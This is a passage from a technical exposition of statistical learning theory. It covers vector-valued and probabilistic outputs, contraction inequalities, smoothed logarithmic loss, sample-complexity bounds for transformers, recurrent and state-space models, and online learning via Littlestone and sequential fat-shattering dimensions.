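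The converse uses a learner for F to learn a single coordinate, say the first. The examples have labels only for that coordinate, so the reduction has to invent the rest. If all labels are binary, coin tosses work. Every function is wrong on a coin toss half the time, so the invented coordinates add the same amount to every function's loss. For real values no single choice works for all distributions, and Raman and colleagues use a search:

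1. Round the other K − 1 coordinates of every function in F to a fine grid, which leaves finitely many patterns on the sample.
2. Fill in the missing labels with each pattern in turn, and run the learner for F each time.
3. Keep the first coordinate of each result, and choose the one with the smallest loss on a fresh sample.

One of the patterns comes from a function whose first coordinate is the best in F₁. With those labels, the learner must do nearly as well as that function, so the learner's first coordinate is accurate enough.

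These reductions show what is learnable, but they require many examples. If learning one coordinate to accuracy ε takes d/ε² examples, accuracy ε/K takes K² times as many, and K² is about 2.5 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary. For general norms, the proof has a factor of K³. Raman and colleagues note that their reductions are neither computationally efficient nor optimal in sample size, and that ERM needs fewer examples.

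However, some dependence on K is unavoidable. Let the inputs be the numbers 1 to K, and let each function assign a bit to every input. At input x, the function outputs that bit in coordinate x and 0 in all other coordinates. Each F_k contains only two functions, so the number of examples needed to learn it does not depend on K. But the K bits are unrelated. If all inputs are equally likely, K/2 examples reveal at most half of the bits, and for some function the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.

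The same example with inputs 1, 2, 3, … and infinitely many coordinates is not learnable, although every F_k still contains two functions. The theorem therefore does not extend to infinitely many coordinates. Raman and colleagues leave open what characterizes learnability in that case.

Covering numbers are also less informative when outputs are infinite-dimensional. Park and Muandet (2022), in *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions*, point out that even the constant functions with values in the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional space have no finite cover at small scales, since the ball contains infinitely many perpendicular vectors of length 1. These constants are still easy to learn with squared loss, because the average of m independent draws from a distribution on the ball is typically within 1/√m of the distribution's mean, whatever the dimension.

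Park and Muandet restrict the outputs to a smaller set to obtain finite covers. For functions of d variables with m bounded derivatives and outputs in a set of finite dimension, the logarithm of the covering number at accuracy α is at most of order α^(−d/m), as for a single real output. If each output is itself a smooth function of d′ variables with m′ derivatives, the exponent becomes −(d/m + d′/m′).

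### Learning probabilities from sampled tokens

In text, the label is a single token, not the vector of true probabilities. Dhanakshirur and Tewari (2026) studied this problem in *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions*, assuming that the true probabilities come from some function in the class. They defined a dimension that combines the fat-shattering and Natarajan dimensions. Each point gets two labels and a threshold. For every pattern of above and below across the points, some function in the class must put the difference between the two labels' probabilities at least γ above or below each point's threshold, as the pattern requires. A class is learnable if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale γ. This again holds if and only if every coordinate class is learnable.

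The lower bound depends on the limited information in each token. A sample of m tokens has at most K^m possible values, so it cannot distinguish many more than K^m functions. If there are d shattered points and a learner sees fewer than about d/(8 ln K) examples, then with probability at least 1/2 its predictions are on the wrong side of the threshold at a quarter or more of the points. For GPT-2's vocabulary, d/(8 ln K) is about d/87.

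Their upper bound for ERM is of order Kd/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the new dimension at a scale proportional to ε/K. The Brier loss is half the squared length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the vector with a 1 for the observed token and 0s elsewhere. For this loss the scale is ε/(576K), which is about 3 × 10^(−9) when ε = 0.1 and K = 50,257. At such a fine scale, the margin may hardly improve a bound based on this dimension.

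Even a small excess Brier loss doesn't ensure an accurate prediction when the probability is spread over many tokens. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over one half of the vocabulary and the model's is uniform over the other half. The distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible, but the excess Brier loss is only 2/K, or 0.00004. The logarithmic loss penalizes this error properly, since it is infinite here. But Dhanakshirur and Tewari assume a bounded loss, so their results cover the logarithmic loss only for restricted or shifted classes.

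### Contraction for vectors

Rademacher complexity can give a better dependence on K, but it requires a contraction inequality for vectors. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, proved one. Suppose that moving the output by a distance t changes the loss by at most Lt. Then

E sup Σᵢ σᵢ ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) ≤ √2 · L · E sup Σᵢ Σ_k σᵢₖ f_k(xᵢ),

where the σᵢₖ are independent random signs, one for each coordinate of each example.

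The proof replaces one loss at a time, as in the scalar case. The losses of two functions f and g at x₁ now differ by at most L times the length of v = f(x₁) − g(x₁). To turn this length into a sum with random signs, Maurer bounds the length of any vector v by √2 times the average of |σ₁v₁ + … + σ_K v_K| over the signs. For v = (1, 1) the length is √2 and the average is 1, so the constant √2 cannot be smaller.

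With a single sign per example, the right-hand side cannot be replaced by a constant times the expected largest length of σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_m f(x_m). Maurer's counterexample uses m perpendicular inputs of length 1, all linear functions that never lengthen a vector, and the length of the output as the loss. For any signs, one of these functions keeps the inputs with sign +1 and sends the others to zero. The signed sum of its losses is the number of plus signs, which averages m/2. The signed sum of the inputs has length √m, and no function in the class can lengthen it. For m = 10,000, the left-hand side is at least 5,000, while the expected length on the right is at most 100. The ratio grows without limit as m increases, so no constant works for every m.

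The double sum is at most the sum of the K coordinates' complexities. If these are all equal, the bound is √2·K·L times the complexity of one coordinate, or about 141,000·L times for K = 100,000. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, reduced this factor to order √K (√K is about 316 for K = 100,000), up to logarithms, for losses that change by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. They cover each coordinate separately and combine the covers. If each coordinate's cover has N members, the combined cover has at most N^K, so the logarithm of its size is at most K times as large. Dudley's integral uses the square root of this logarithm, which gives the factor √K.

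Foster and Rakhlin's bound uses the coordinate complexity on the worst possible sample, not the actual one, and they show that this is necessary. In their example there are K different inputs, equally common in the sample, and each coordinate is nonzero at only one of them. Every coordinate has a small complexity on this sample, but the loss depends on a different coordinate at each input, so the complexities of all K coordinates add up. A bound in terms of the actual sample must therefore include a factor proportional to K.

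Both inequalities apply to the logarithmic loss as a function of the scores. Its steepest slope is at most √2, and changing every score by at most t changes the loss by at most 2t. If the last layer computes scores Wx from inputs of length at most 1, and the squared entries of W sum to at most B², then by Maurer's bound for such linear functions the Rademacher complexity of the losses is at most 2B√(K/m). The bound grows with √K rather than K because the limit B² applies to all rows of W together.

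One of 50,257 tokens must have a score of ln 50,256, or about 10.8, to get a probability of 1/2 when all other scores are zero. With B = 11, the complexity term in the generalization bound, 2 Rad_S(ℓ∘F), falls to 0.1 nats at about 10 billion examples. This estimate covers only the last layer, with the rest of the network fixed in advance.

Park and Muandet object that the double sum depends on the choice of axes. For one input and two constant functions with outputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the expected supremum is 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the outputs become ±(0.71, 0.71) and the expected supremum drops to 0.71, although the class is the same. They recommend covering numbers instead, since rotation does not change distances.

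The objection matters most for vectors without natural axes, such as a network's internal representations, and less for token scores, where each axis belongs to a token. Maurer's theorem also holds with independent standard Gaussian numbers in place of the signs and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 in place of √2. Rotating a vector of such numbers does not change its distribution, so this version gives the same value for any choice of perpendicular axes.

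### The logarithmic loss has no upper limit

A loss with a bounded slope can still be unbounded. Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities require a limit on how much one example can contribute, but −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose a token occurs once in a million cases, and a model scores it so low that the loss in those cases is a million nats. These cases add 1 nat to the true average loss, but a sample of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing none of them, in which case the sample loss omits that nat entirely. This can happen with a single fixed function, so a small class or a finite fat-shattering dimension does not prevent it.

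One remedy is to restrict the model's scores to lie between −B and B. The loss is then at most 2B + ln K, or about 31 nats for B = 10 and GPT-2's vocabulary. *Multiplicative Oracle Inequalities for Transductive Learning via Level-Set Aggregation* (2026) analyzes logarithmic loss under a related assumption, which limits the ratios between the probabilities that different models give the same outcome.

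An unlimited penalty also affects which function a learner selects. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.01, and the class contains only two constant predictions of this probability, 0 and 0.5. The prediction 0 is much closer to the truth, but its average logarithmic loss is infinite, so with enough data ERM selects 0.5. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) proves that when no function in the class is exactly right, the minimizer of logarithmic loss can have an average absolute error, relative to the true probabilities, that is larger than the class's best by an arbitrarily large factor.

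### Mixing in a uniform distribution

The usual repair replaces the model's probabilities p_k with

q_k = (1 − w)p_k + w/K,

where w is a small weight. Every token then has probability at least w/K, so the loss is at most ln(K/w). For K = 50,257 and w = 0.1, the smallest probability is about 0.000002 and the largest loss is ln 502,570 ≈ 13.1 nats. A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8.

Mixing raises the loss on any token by at most −ln(1 − w), because q_k is at least (1 − w)p_k. For w = 0.1, the bound is 0.105 nats.

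| Weight w | Largest possible loss (nats) | Largest increase on any token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 17.7 | 0.001 |

Hoeffding's inequality now applies. For w = 0.1 the loss has a range of 13.0 nats, so estimating the average loss of one fixed model takes about 170 times as many examples as estimating an error rate to the same numerical accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.1 nats and δ = 0.01, this is about 45,000 independent examples instead of 265.

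Smoothing also makes it possible to learn with logarithmic loss. If ERM on the smoothed loss returns a function whose smoothed loss is within ε of the best in the class, then at w = 0.1 that loss is at most 0.105 + ε above the true loss of the best original function. When the vocabulary is finite and the coordinate classes of probabilities have finite fat_γ at every scale, enough data makes ε as small as desired, and a smaller w reduces the 0.105. However, the scale has to be very fine, because at w = 0.1 a change of 0.00000002 in a probability can change the smoothed loss by 0.01 nats. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) likewise uses maximum likelihood over a smoothed class when the true distribution lies outside the original one.

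The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, and how much of it carries over to the original depends on which quantity we measure. Mixing keeps the order of the probabilities, so the top token and its error rate stay the same. The probability vector moves by a distance of at most w. But the original model's logarithmic loss can exceed the smoothed loss by any amount. In the rare-token example, smoothing cuts the loss on that token from a million nats to 13.1, and we could not detect the difference from a bound on the smoothed loss.

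Smoothing can also change which function ERM selects. In the example with predictions 0 and 0.5, mixing with w = 0.1 turns them into 0.05 and 0.5. Their average losses are then 0.08 and 0.69, so ERM now selects the first, which is closer to the truth.

Bounds for trained language models use this mixture to evaluate the loss, but it would generate poor text. With w = 0.1, one token in ten on average would be drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and a 100-token passage would have only about a 0.003% chance of containing no such token.

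## Transformers and recurrent networks on inputs of bounded length

A language model's input is a sequence of at most T tokens. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention passes information between positions. To update position i, attention computes a query vector for i, and a key vector and a value vector for every position j up to i. The score of position j is the inner product of i's query and j's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the value vectors. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.

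Every position uses the same weight matrices, so the number of parameters does not depend on T, but the number of examples needed may still depend on it. Here an example is a whole sequence with one label, such as a product review labeled positive or negative. The sequences must be independent draws from one distribution, but the tokens within a sequence can depend on each other in any way.

### Counting regions with attention

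Yang and colleagues study hard attention, in which each position averages only the values at its highest-scoring positions, weighting them equally. Softmax attention approaches hard attention as all the scores are multiplied by an increasingly large factor. For transformers with W weights, L layers and inputs of length T, they prove that the VC dimension is at most of order WL log(TW). For some architectures it is at least of order WL log(TW/L). The upper bound for ReLU networks without attention is of order WL log W, so the input length adds only a term of order WL log T.

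For W = 10^8, L = 12 and T = 1,024, log₂(TW) is about 36.6. Ignoring constant factors, the upper bound is about 4.4 × 10^10 and the lower bound is about 4.0 × 10^10. Doubling the length T adds 1.2 × 10^9 to each bound, or about 3%.

The upper bound extends the region count for ReLU networks, which fixes the inputs and divides the space of weights into regions where no ReLU switches on or off. Attention adds comparisons to this count. For each query, knowing which of every two positions scores higher, or whether they tie, is enough to find the highest-scoring positions. Each comparison is the sign of a polynomial in the weights. A sequence of 1,024 tokens needs about 179 million comparisons for each attention head, one of several copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel in a layer.

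In general the number of comparisons grows like T³. But the number of regions grows like the Wth power of the number of polynomials, so its logarithm grows by only about 3W log T per layer, or 3WL log T in total. Within a region the highest-scoring positions stay the same, so the attention output is an average of value vectors with fixed coefficients. It is still a polynomial in the network's weights, and its degree rises by a fixed amount per layer. If the feedforward part uses gated units, which multiply two numbers computed from the previous layer, the degree can grow exponentially with depth. The bound then increases to order WL² log T, ignoring other logarithms.

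### Using the input as a lookup table

For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues build a transformer that looks up its labels in the input. Let T = 9, with eight table positions numbered 0 to 7 and a query at the end. In the i-th of three input sequences, table position t holds the number t and the i-th binary digit of t.

Suppose the three labels should be 1, 0 and 1. The binary form of 5 is 101, so we store 5 in one of the network's weights. Attention then retrieves the digit at position 5 in each sequence, and these digits are the three labels. Every other pattern of labels appears at another position, so changing this one weight can produce all eight patterns, which means the network shatters the three sequences. In general, one lookup over T positions can produce any pattern of about log₂ T labels.

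To find the position that matches a stored number s, the network gives position t the score 2st − t². This equals s² − (s − t)², which is largest at t = s.

A single weight can also store an address for each of the L layers, as successive digits in base 2T. For T = 9 the base is 18, and the addresses 5 and 3 become 5 + 3/18 ≈ 5.17. The first layer retrieves the nearest position, 5, then subtracts 5 and multiplies by 18, which leaves 3 as the address for the second layer. If the number of such weights is proportional to W and each handles its own group of sequences, the network shatters on the order of WL log T sequences. The remaining term in the lower bound, WL log(W/L), comes from ordinary ReLU networks, which are a special case of transformers.

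*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gave an earlier lower bound that grows like log T for a fixed number of weights. That bound left open whether the length only adds a log T term to the dimension. The lookup construction shows that log T multiplies WL.

### Exact arithmetic and thresholded outputs

The construction needs very precise weights. For L = 12 and T = 1,024, one weight holds 12 digits in base 2,048, which takes 132 bits. A network with 16-bit weights can shatter at most 16 points per weight, because n such weights can represent at most 2^(16n) functions. For 10^8 weights, the limit is 1.6 billion sequences of any length, about 1/27 of the figure for exact arithmetic. Counting functions may therefore give the better bound for a network on a real computer.

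The theorem concerns the 0-1 loss of a thresholded output, and a similar result holds for the highest-scoring token. But the proof also covers real-valued outputs. Within each region, the network's output before thresholding is a polynomial in the weights for each input, and it is still a polynomial after we subtract a separate threshold for each input. The same count therefore bounds the pseudo-dimension of this output. If we clip the output to a fixed range, the guarantees for finite pseudo-dimension apply.

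Yang and colleagues also assume that the network has no normalization layers and that its position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the input, stay fixed during training.

### Why softmax is harder

When softmax attention has two positions with scores a and b, the first position gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), which is the standard sigmoid of a − b. A softmax transformer can therefore imitate a network of sigmoids. Region counting fails for such networks, and the known bounds are much larger than for ReLU networks.

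Dooley and colleagues prove that for a fixed softmax architecture, the VC dimension grows at most like T⁴, where T is the input length. Their proof uses a theorem of Askold Khovanskii that bounds the number of separate pieces in the solution set of a system of equations with exponentials. The logarithm of that bound grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Attention computes one exponential for each pair of positions, or about T² in total, so the logarithm grows like T⁴.

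The true dimension may grow much more slowly. The lower bound in the same paper is only of order T, and it uses a different position encoding for each function the transformer has to compute. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) derives another upper bound by counting a transformer's operations and exponentials, and notes that this bound should be tighter.

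Even a loose bound can show that an architecture cannot compute some functions. A symmetric function depends only on how often each symbol occurs in the input. With six symbols, the class of all symmetric functions has a VC dimension of order T⁵. For large T this exceeds the T⁴ bound, so no fixed softmax architecture can compute all of these functions, even with arbitrary real weights.

Dooley and colleagues also keep the weights fixed and vary part of the input, as a user does when trying different prompts. If that part can be any real vectors, the bound is of order T⁶. For prompts made of tokens, counting the possible prompts gives a much better bound. There are 50,257^100 prompts of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, so the VC dimension is at most about 1,560. By the finite-class bound, for any loss between 0 and 1, about 54,000 examples ensure with 99% probability that every such prompt's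 average loss on them is within 0.1 of its true value.

### A guarantee without explicit constants

Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) prove in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* that softmax transformers with real vector outputs have finite sample complexity, but they do not compute how large it is. Their proof requires a condition that rules out functions that oscillate forever, like sin(θx).

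An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets that includes every set described by polynomial equations and inequalities and is closed under finite unions, complements, products and projections. Every set of real numbers in the collection must be a finite union of points and intervals. A function is definable in the structure if its graph is in the collection. The sine function on the whole real line is not definable in any o-minimal structure, because the numbers with sin x > 0 form infinitely many separate intervals.

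Some o-minimal structures contain the exponential function, and combining definable functions produces definable functions, so it is enough to check a network's building blocks one at a time. Linear layers, ReLUs, sigmoids, softmax attention and normalization are all definable. Position encodings made from sines are also definable, because a limit on the input length restricts the sines to a bounded range. If training can change their frequencies, the frequencies must be bounded too. The modified sigmoid of Anthony and Bartlett, which has infinite VC dimension, is not definable because it contains a sine on the whole line.

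The case of a network with a single weight θ shows why definable functions can shatter only a limited number of points. For an input x and a threshold r, the weights with f_θ(x) > r form a finite union of points and intervals. By o-minimality, a single limit N on the number of these pieces holds for all x and r. With m inputs, the pieces have at most 2Nm endpoints, which divide the line into at most 4Nm + 1 points and intervals. Within each of these points and intervals, every output stays on the same side of its threshold, so there are at most 4Nm + 1 patterns of outputs above and below their thresholds. For N = 10 and nine inputs, this is 361, fewer than the 512 patterns needed for shattering. Networks with more weights require counting regions in higher dimensions.

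The theorem applies to any fixed architecture with definable parts and any definable loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample loss is within ε of the true loss for all settings of the weights at once, provided that the number of examples is at least

C(K ln²(K/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

C is a universal constant, while K depends on the architecture and the loss but not on the distribution or the size of the weights. For binary classification, K ln²(K/ε) becomes K. The squared logarithm may be unnecessary for other losses too. Since the thresholds can vary from point to point, the class of losses has finite pseudo-dimension, and Baraud's bound gives a rate without the logarithm.

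The smoothed logarithmic loss meets the conditions once we divide it by its largest value, so the theorem covers a softmax transformer's token probabilities as well as its top token. But Kratsios and colleagues give no value for C or K, so we cannot use the formula to determine whether a million examples are enough for a particular network. The input length is part of the fixed architecture, and K can grow with it in an unknown way.

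They conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse a property to distinguish between standard architectures. These architectures all have it automatically at a fixed numerical precision, and the new theorem shows that they have it even without rounding.

### Bounds from the size of the weights

Norm-based bounds, like the spectral bound for feedforward networks, depend on the size of the weights. They apply directly to real-valued outputs if the loss is bounded and has a limited slope.

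Attention suits this approach because its weights add up to 1. Its output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so its norm is never larger than the largest norm among them, however long the input is. Sequence length still affects the bound of Edelman and colleagues, because their cover has to be accurate at every token of every sequence. For m sequences of length T, that is mT tokens, and the logarithm of the cover's size grows like log(mT).

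Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove the dependence on sequence length. Suppose the absolute values of the coordinates in each input vector x add up to at most 1. Since Wx is a sum of the columns of W weighted by the coordinates of x, moving each column by at most ε changes Wx by at most ε for every such x. A cover therefore only needs to approximate the columns of W, however many tokens there are.

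Like the spectral bound, both bounds can grow exponentially with depth. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar calculation, in which a layer can multiply an error by 5 even if all its norms are at most 1, so 12 layers can multiply it by about 240 million.

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, avoid much of this growth by splitting each weight matrix in two according to its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors in certain perpendicular directions. The part with large singular values has low rank, so it has relatively few free parameters, and the amplification of errors enters their count only through a logarithm. The rest is small enough for a norm-based cover. An index p sets the balance, from p = 0, which uses only the rank, to p = 2, which uses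 the sum of the squared entries. The bound holds for all choices of p at once, so one can pick the best value for each matrix after training.

The table below uses their comparison for the case where only the spectral norm of each matrix is bounded. The gap between sample and true loss is then about B/√m, ignoring constants and logarithms. N is the length of the vector at each position, and C is the factor by which a layer can amplify errors. The last two columns are for L = 12, N = 768 and C = 2.

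| Bound | Dependence on T | B | Value of B | Sequences for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | logarithmic | C^L L^(3/2) N | 1.3 × 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Trauger and Tewari | none | C^L L^(3/2) N^(3/2) | 3.6 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | logarithmic | √L · N | 2,660 | 7.1 × 10^8 |

Trauger and Tewari's bound has no logarithm of T, but in this comparison it is 28 times as large as the bound with the logarithm, because it uses a norm of the weights that can be √N times as large. For matrices with few nonzero entries, their bound can be much smaller than the table shows. In the last row, B² is LN², a third of the 3LN² layer weights in the simplified transformer that Sakai and Imaizumi analyze, so the row is essentially a count of weights.

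Sakai and Imaizumi also computed the main factor of their bound for BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018, using released versions of several sizes. This factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the corresponding factor from Edelman and colleagues. But the best index was 0 for every matrix in every model, so the test did not show any benefit from intermediate values. They expect the bounds themselves to be vacuous at these sizes.

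Li and colleagues report a faster rate, in which the excess loss over the best function in the class falls like 1/m instead of 1/√m. Their norm-based version does not seem to follow from their own lemmas. Leaving out constants, their general bound is

(1/m) ln N(α) + α,

where N(α) is the covering number at accuracy α. For weights of limited size, their lemma bounds ln N(α) by G/α² for some number G, but the theorem uses ln(G/α²) in its place. With the lemma's value, the best choice of α is about (G/m)^(1/3), and the bound falls only like m^(−1/3).

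Their rank-based version does reach 1/m up to logarithmic factors, but it assumes that the logarithm of the covering number for matrices of rank r is proportional to r, with no factor for their width. Even a matrix of rank 1 contains a free vector with as many coordinates as the input, and Sakai and Imaizumi's cover for low-rank matrices includes a factor for width.

### Prompts that contain training examples

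Longer inputs can also lead to smaller bounds. He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, consider prompts that each contain t solved examples of a linear regression problem and a new input to predict. The coefficients differ from prompt to prompt. For a one-layer transformer without position encodings, trained on m prompts, their bound on the Rademacher complexity falls roughly like √(ln t/(mt)). Trainable position encodings add a term of order 1/√m, which does not shrink as t grows. The order of the examples in a prompt doesn't affect the answer, so here the encodings make the model more flexible without giving it useful information.

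The decrease with t depends on the doubtful assumption that any two distant settings of the weights produce clearly different regression coefficients. The transformer has far more weights than coefficients, so a continuous map from weights to coefficients must send many different settings to the same result. Still, in He and Xing's simulations the gap between training and test loss was consistently larger with trainable encodings, which agrees with the main prediction.

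### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a state vector and, at each step, applies the same function to the state and the next token. Over T steps this amounts to a feedforward network with T layers that share their weights. A longer input therefore has the same effect as a deeper network, whereas a transformer has the same number of layers for every input. The table shows how the VC dimension grows for w weights and T steps when the final output is thresholded.

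| Recurrent function | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Linear | at most w log T |
| ReLU | at most wT log(wT) |
| Sigmoid | between wT and w⁴T² |

In a linear recurrent network, each step multiplies the state by the same matrix, so the final output on a sequence of length T is a polynomial of degree at most T + 1 in the weights. Warren's lemma on the signs of polynomials then implies that a network with 1,000 weights can shatter fewer than 16,500 sequences of length 1,024. For sequences of a million steps, the limit rises only to about 27,000. Dasgupta and Sontag proved in the 1990s that the VC dimension of linear recurrent classifiers grows logarithmically with sequence length.

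With ReLUs, the region-counting argument subdivides the weight space again at every step, which gives the factor T. For sigmoids, *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* (2023) cites the lower bound wT and an upper bound of w⁴T² that Koiran and Sontag proved in 1998. The earlier bound for feedforward sigmoid networks, (weights × units)², gives the same upper bound, since the unrolled network has w weights and at most wT units. For w = 1,000 and T = 1,024, the two bounds are about 10^6 and 10^18, ignoring constants.

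These results carry over to real-valued outputs in the same way as for feedforward networks. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives the resulting bound on the pseudo-dimension, which again depends on the number of weights and the maximum input length.

The growth with T relies on exact arithmetic. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* shows that for a sigmoid network with random noise of size σ in its computation, the sample complexity for the ramp loss is of order w log(T/σ), ignoring other logarithms. With w = 1,000, T = 1,024 and σ = 0.000001, this is about 30,000, compared with at least a million for the noiseless network. Because σ appears only inside the logarithm, the noise can be smaller than a computer's rounding errors, which makes the noisy and noiseless networks practically the same.

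### State-space models

State-space models are recurrent models whose state changes linearly from step to step, usually with nonlinear layers in between. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) studies a class of exponentially stable sequence models, in which each input's influence shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. If that factor is 0.9, an input from 100 steps earlier has at most about 0.003% of its original influence.

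For this class, the logarithm of the covering number at accuracy ε is at most Cp log(C/ε), where p depends on the dimensions of the model and C on the rate of decay. Neither depends on the input length, so longer sequences do not require more examples. The bound applies directly to real-valued outputs because it bounds a covering number. But the closer the decay factor is to 1, the longer earlier inputs can affect the output, and C may be much larger.

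## Sequential fat-shattering dimension and dependent data

The sample size in the bounds for transformers and recurrent networks is the number of independent sequences, but language models' training data is usually measured in tokens, and tokens in the same document are not independent. Suppose half of all documents use British spelling, and a function outputs 1 at every token in those documents and 0 at every other token. Its true average is 0.5, and on a million independent tokens its sample average would typically be within 0.0005 of that. But in a sample of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, every token in a document gets the same output. The sample average is then the share of the 1,000 documents that use British spelling, which is typically off by about 0.016, or 32 times as much.

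A finite fat_γ is not enough to guarantee generalization on dependent data, because the guarantee can fail even for one fixed function. Counting documents instead of tokens as examples restores it, but then a single long text is only one example.

### Learning in rounds

Another approach, usually called online learning, makes no assumption about where the data come from. In round t, the learner receives an input x_t, predicts a number, sees the correct label y_t, and incurs the absolute loss. An opponent who knows all earlier predictions may choose the inputs and labels. Text fits this format if x_t is the text so far and y_t records what comes next.

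No learner can guarantee a small total loss on arbitrary labels, so the goal is small regret, which is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus that of the best single function in the class, chosen in hindsight. A class is online learnable if some learner, possibly randomized, has an expected regret per round that goes to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

Every finite class F is learnable in rounds. The learner gives each function a weight that shrinks exponentially with the function's total past loss, and predicts the weighted average of the functions' outputs. For losses between 0 and 1, its average regret over T rounds is at most √(ln|F|/(2T)).

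### Half-lines and the Littlestone dimension

Half-lines have VC dimension 1, and 106 independent vials were enough to learn them in the earlier example. But an opponent can use binary search to make half-lines impossible to learn. In the tree below, the opponent starts at the top and follows the branch for each label it reveals. Each path ends at a cutoff a for which the half-line x ≥ a fits both labels on that path.

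```
                      x = 1/2
               1 /               \ 0
           x = 1/4               x = 3/4
         1 /     \ 0           1 /     \ 0
     a = 1/8   a = 3/8     a = 5/8   a = 7/8
```

The opponent can always reveal the label the learner did not predict, because either label leaves half the interval of possible cutoffs. After 20 rounds the learner has made 20 mistakes, but the cutoffs in about a millionth of the original interval still fit every label. If the learner randomizes its predictions, the opponent can choose each label by a fair coin toss, and the learner is then wrong half the time on average.

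A class of two-valued functions shatters a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some function in the class produces all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. It is infinite for half-lines, because a binary search for the endpoint can go on forever. The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, because we can turn a shattered set into a shattered tree by assigning each point to its own level and putting it at every node there.

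Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that when some function in the class fits every label, the best deterministic learner makes exactly as many mistakes in the worst case as the Littlestone dimension of the class. For each new input, his learner splits the functions that fit all earlier labels by their output on that input, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension d as the whole, because joining their trees under the new input would give a tree of depth d + 1. The dimension of the remaining functions therefore falls with every mistake.

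On a computer, the dimension of half-lines is finite. With 2^64 possible inputs it is 64, because binary search runs out of inputs after 64 steps.

### Adding a margin

For real-valued functions, each node of the tree has an input and a threshold. The class γ-shatters the tree if, for every path, some function is at least γ above the threshold wherever the path takes the "above" branch and at least γ below it wherever the path takes the "below" branch. The sequential fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the depth of the deepest tree that the class γ-shatters. With a threshold of 1/2 at every node, half-lines shatter the previous tree with a margin of 1/2. If all nodes on a level have the same input and threshold, the definition reduces to that of fat_γ.

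Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2015), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, proved that a class of bounded functions is learnable in rounds with absolute loss if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale. (They use a margin of γ/2 on each side.)

The coin-toss argument for fat_γ also shows why the sequential dimension must be finite. For outputs between 0 and 1, the opponent follows a random path down a γ-shattered tree, using the label 1 for "above" and 0 for "below". The expected regret is then at least γ per round until the path reaches the bottom of the tree.

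For the other direction, it is enough to approximate the class by a finite family of predictors and apply exponential weights to them. In *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* (Shao and Tao, 2026), a predictor's output in round t may depend on all inputs up to that round. For every function and every sequence of inputs, some predictor in the family must be within ε of the function on average over the rounds. For outputs between 0 and 1, a family of at most (C/ε)^d predictors suffices, where C is a constant and d is the sequential dimension at a scale proportional to ε. The regret per round is then at most

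ε + √(d ln(C/ε)/(2T)).

Earlier covers of this kind grew with the number of rounds. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari asked whether a finite cover could avoid this growth, and Shao and Tao's result settles the question.

The theorem applies only to losses that behave like the absolute loss. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Supervised Online Learnability*, define a more general dimension that determines online learnability for any bounded loss.

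### Sequential Rademacher complexity

The sequential version of Rademacher complexity uses one set of coin tosses for two purposes. Given a tree of depth T with an input at each node, the signs σ₁, …, σ_T choose the path, and the functions in the class also try to match them:

Rad_T^seq(F) = max E sup (1/T)(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_T f(x_T)).

The maximum is over all trees, and each x_t depends on the signs before σ_t. Rakhlin and colleagues show that, for outputs and labels between −1 and 1, the best achievable regret per round is between one and two times this number.

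For half-lines, every path through the binary-search tree has a function that outputs 1 at each plus sign and 0 at each minus sign, so the sequential Rademacher complexity is 1/2 for every T. On 10,000 distinct points fixed in advance, the ordinary Rademacher complexity is about 0.008.

For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most R, the complexity is at most BR/√T, the same bound as for independent data. The earlier proof uses only the average squared length of σ₁x₁ + … + σ_T x_T. It still works because each new sign is independent of everything before it, so the products of different terms average to zero.

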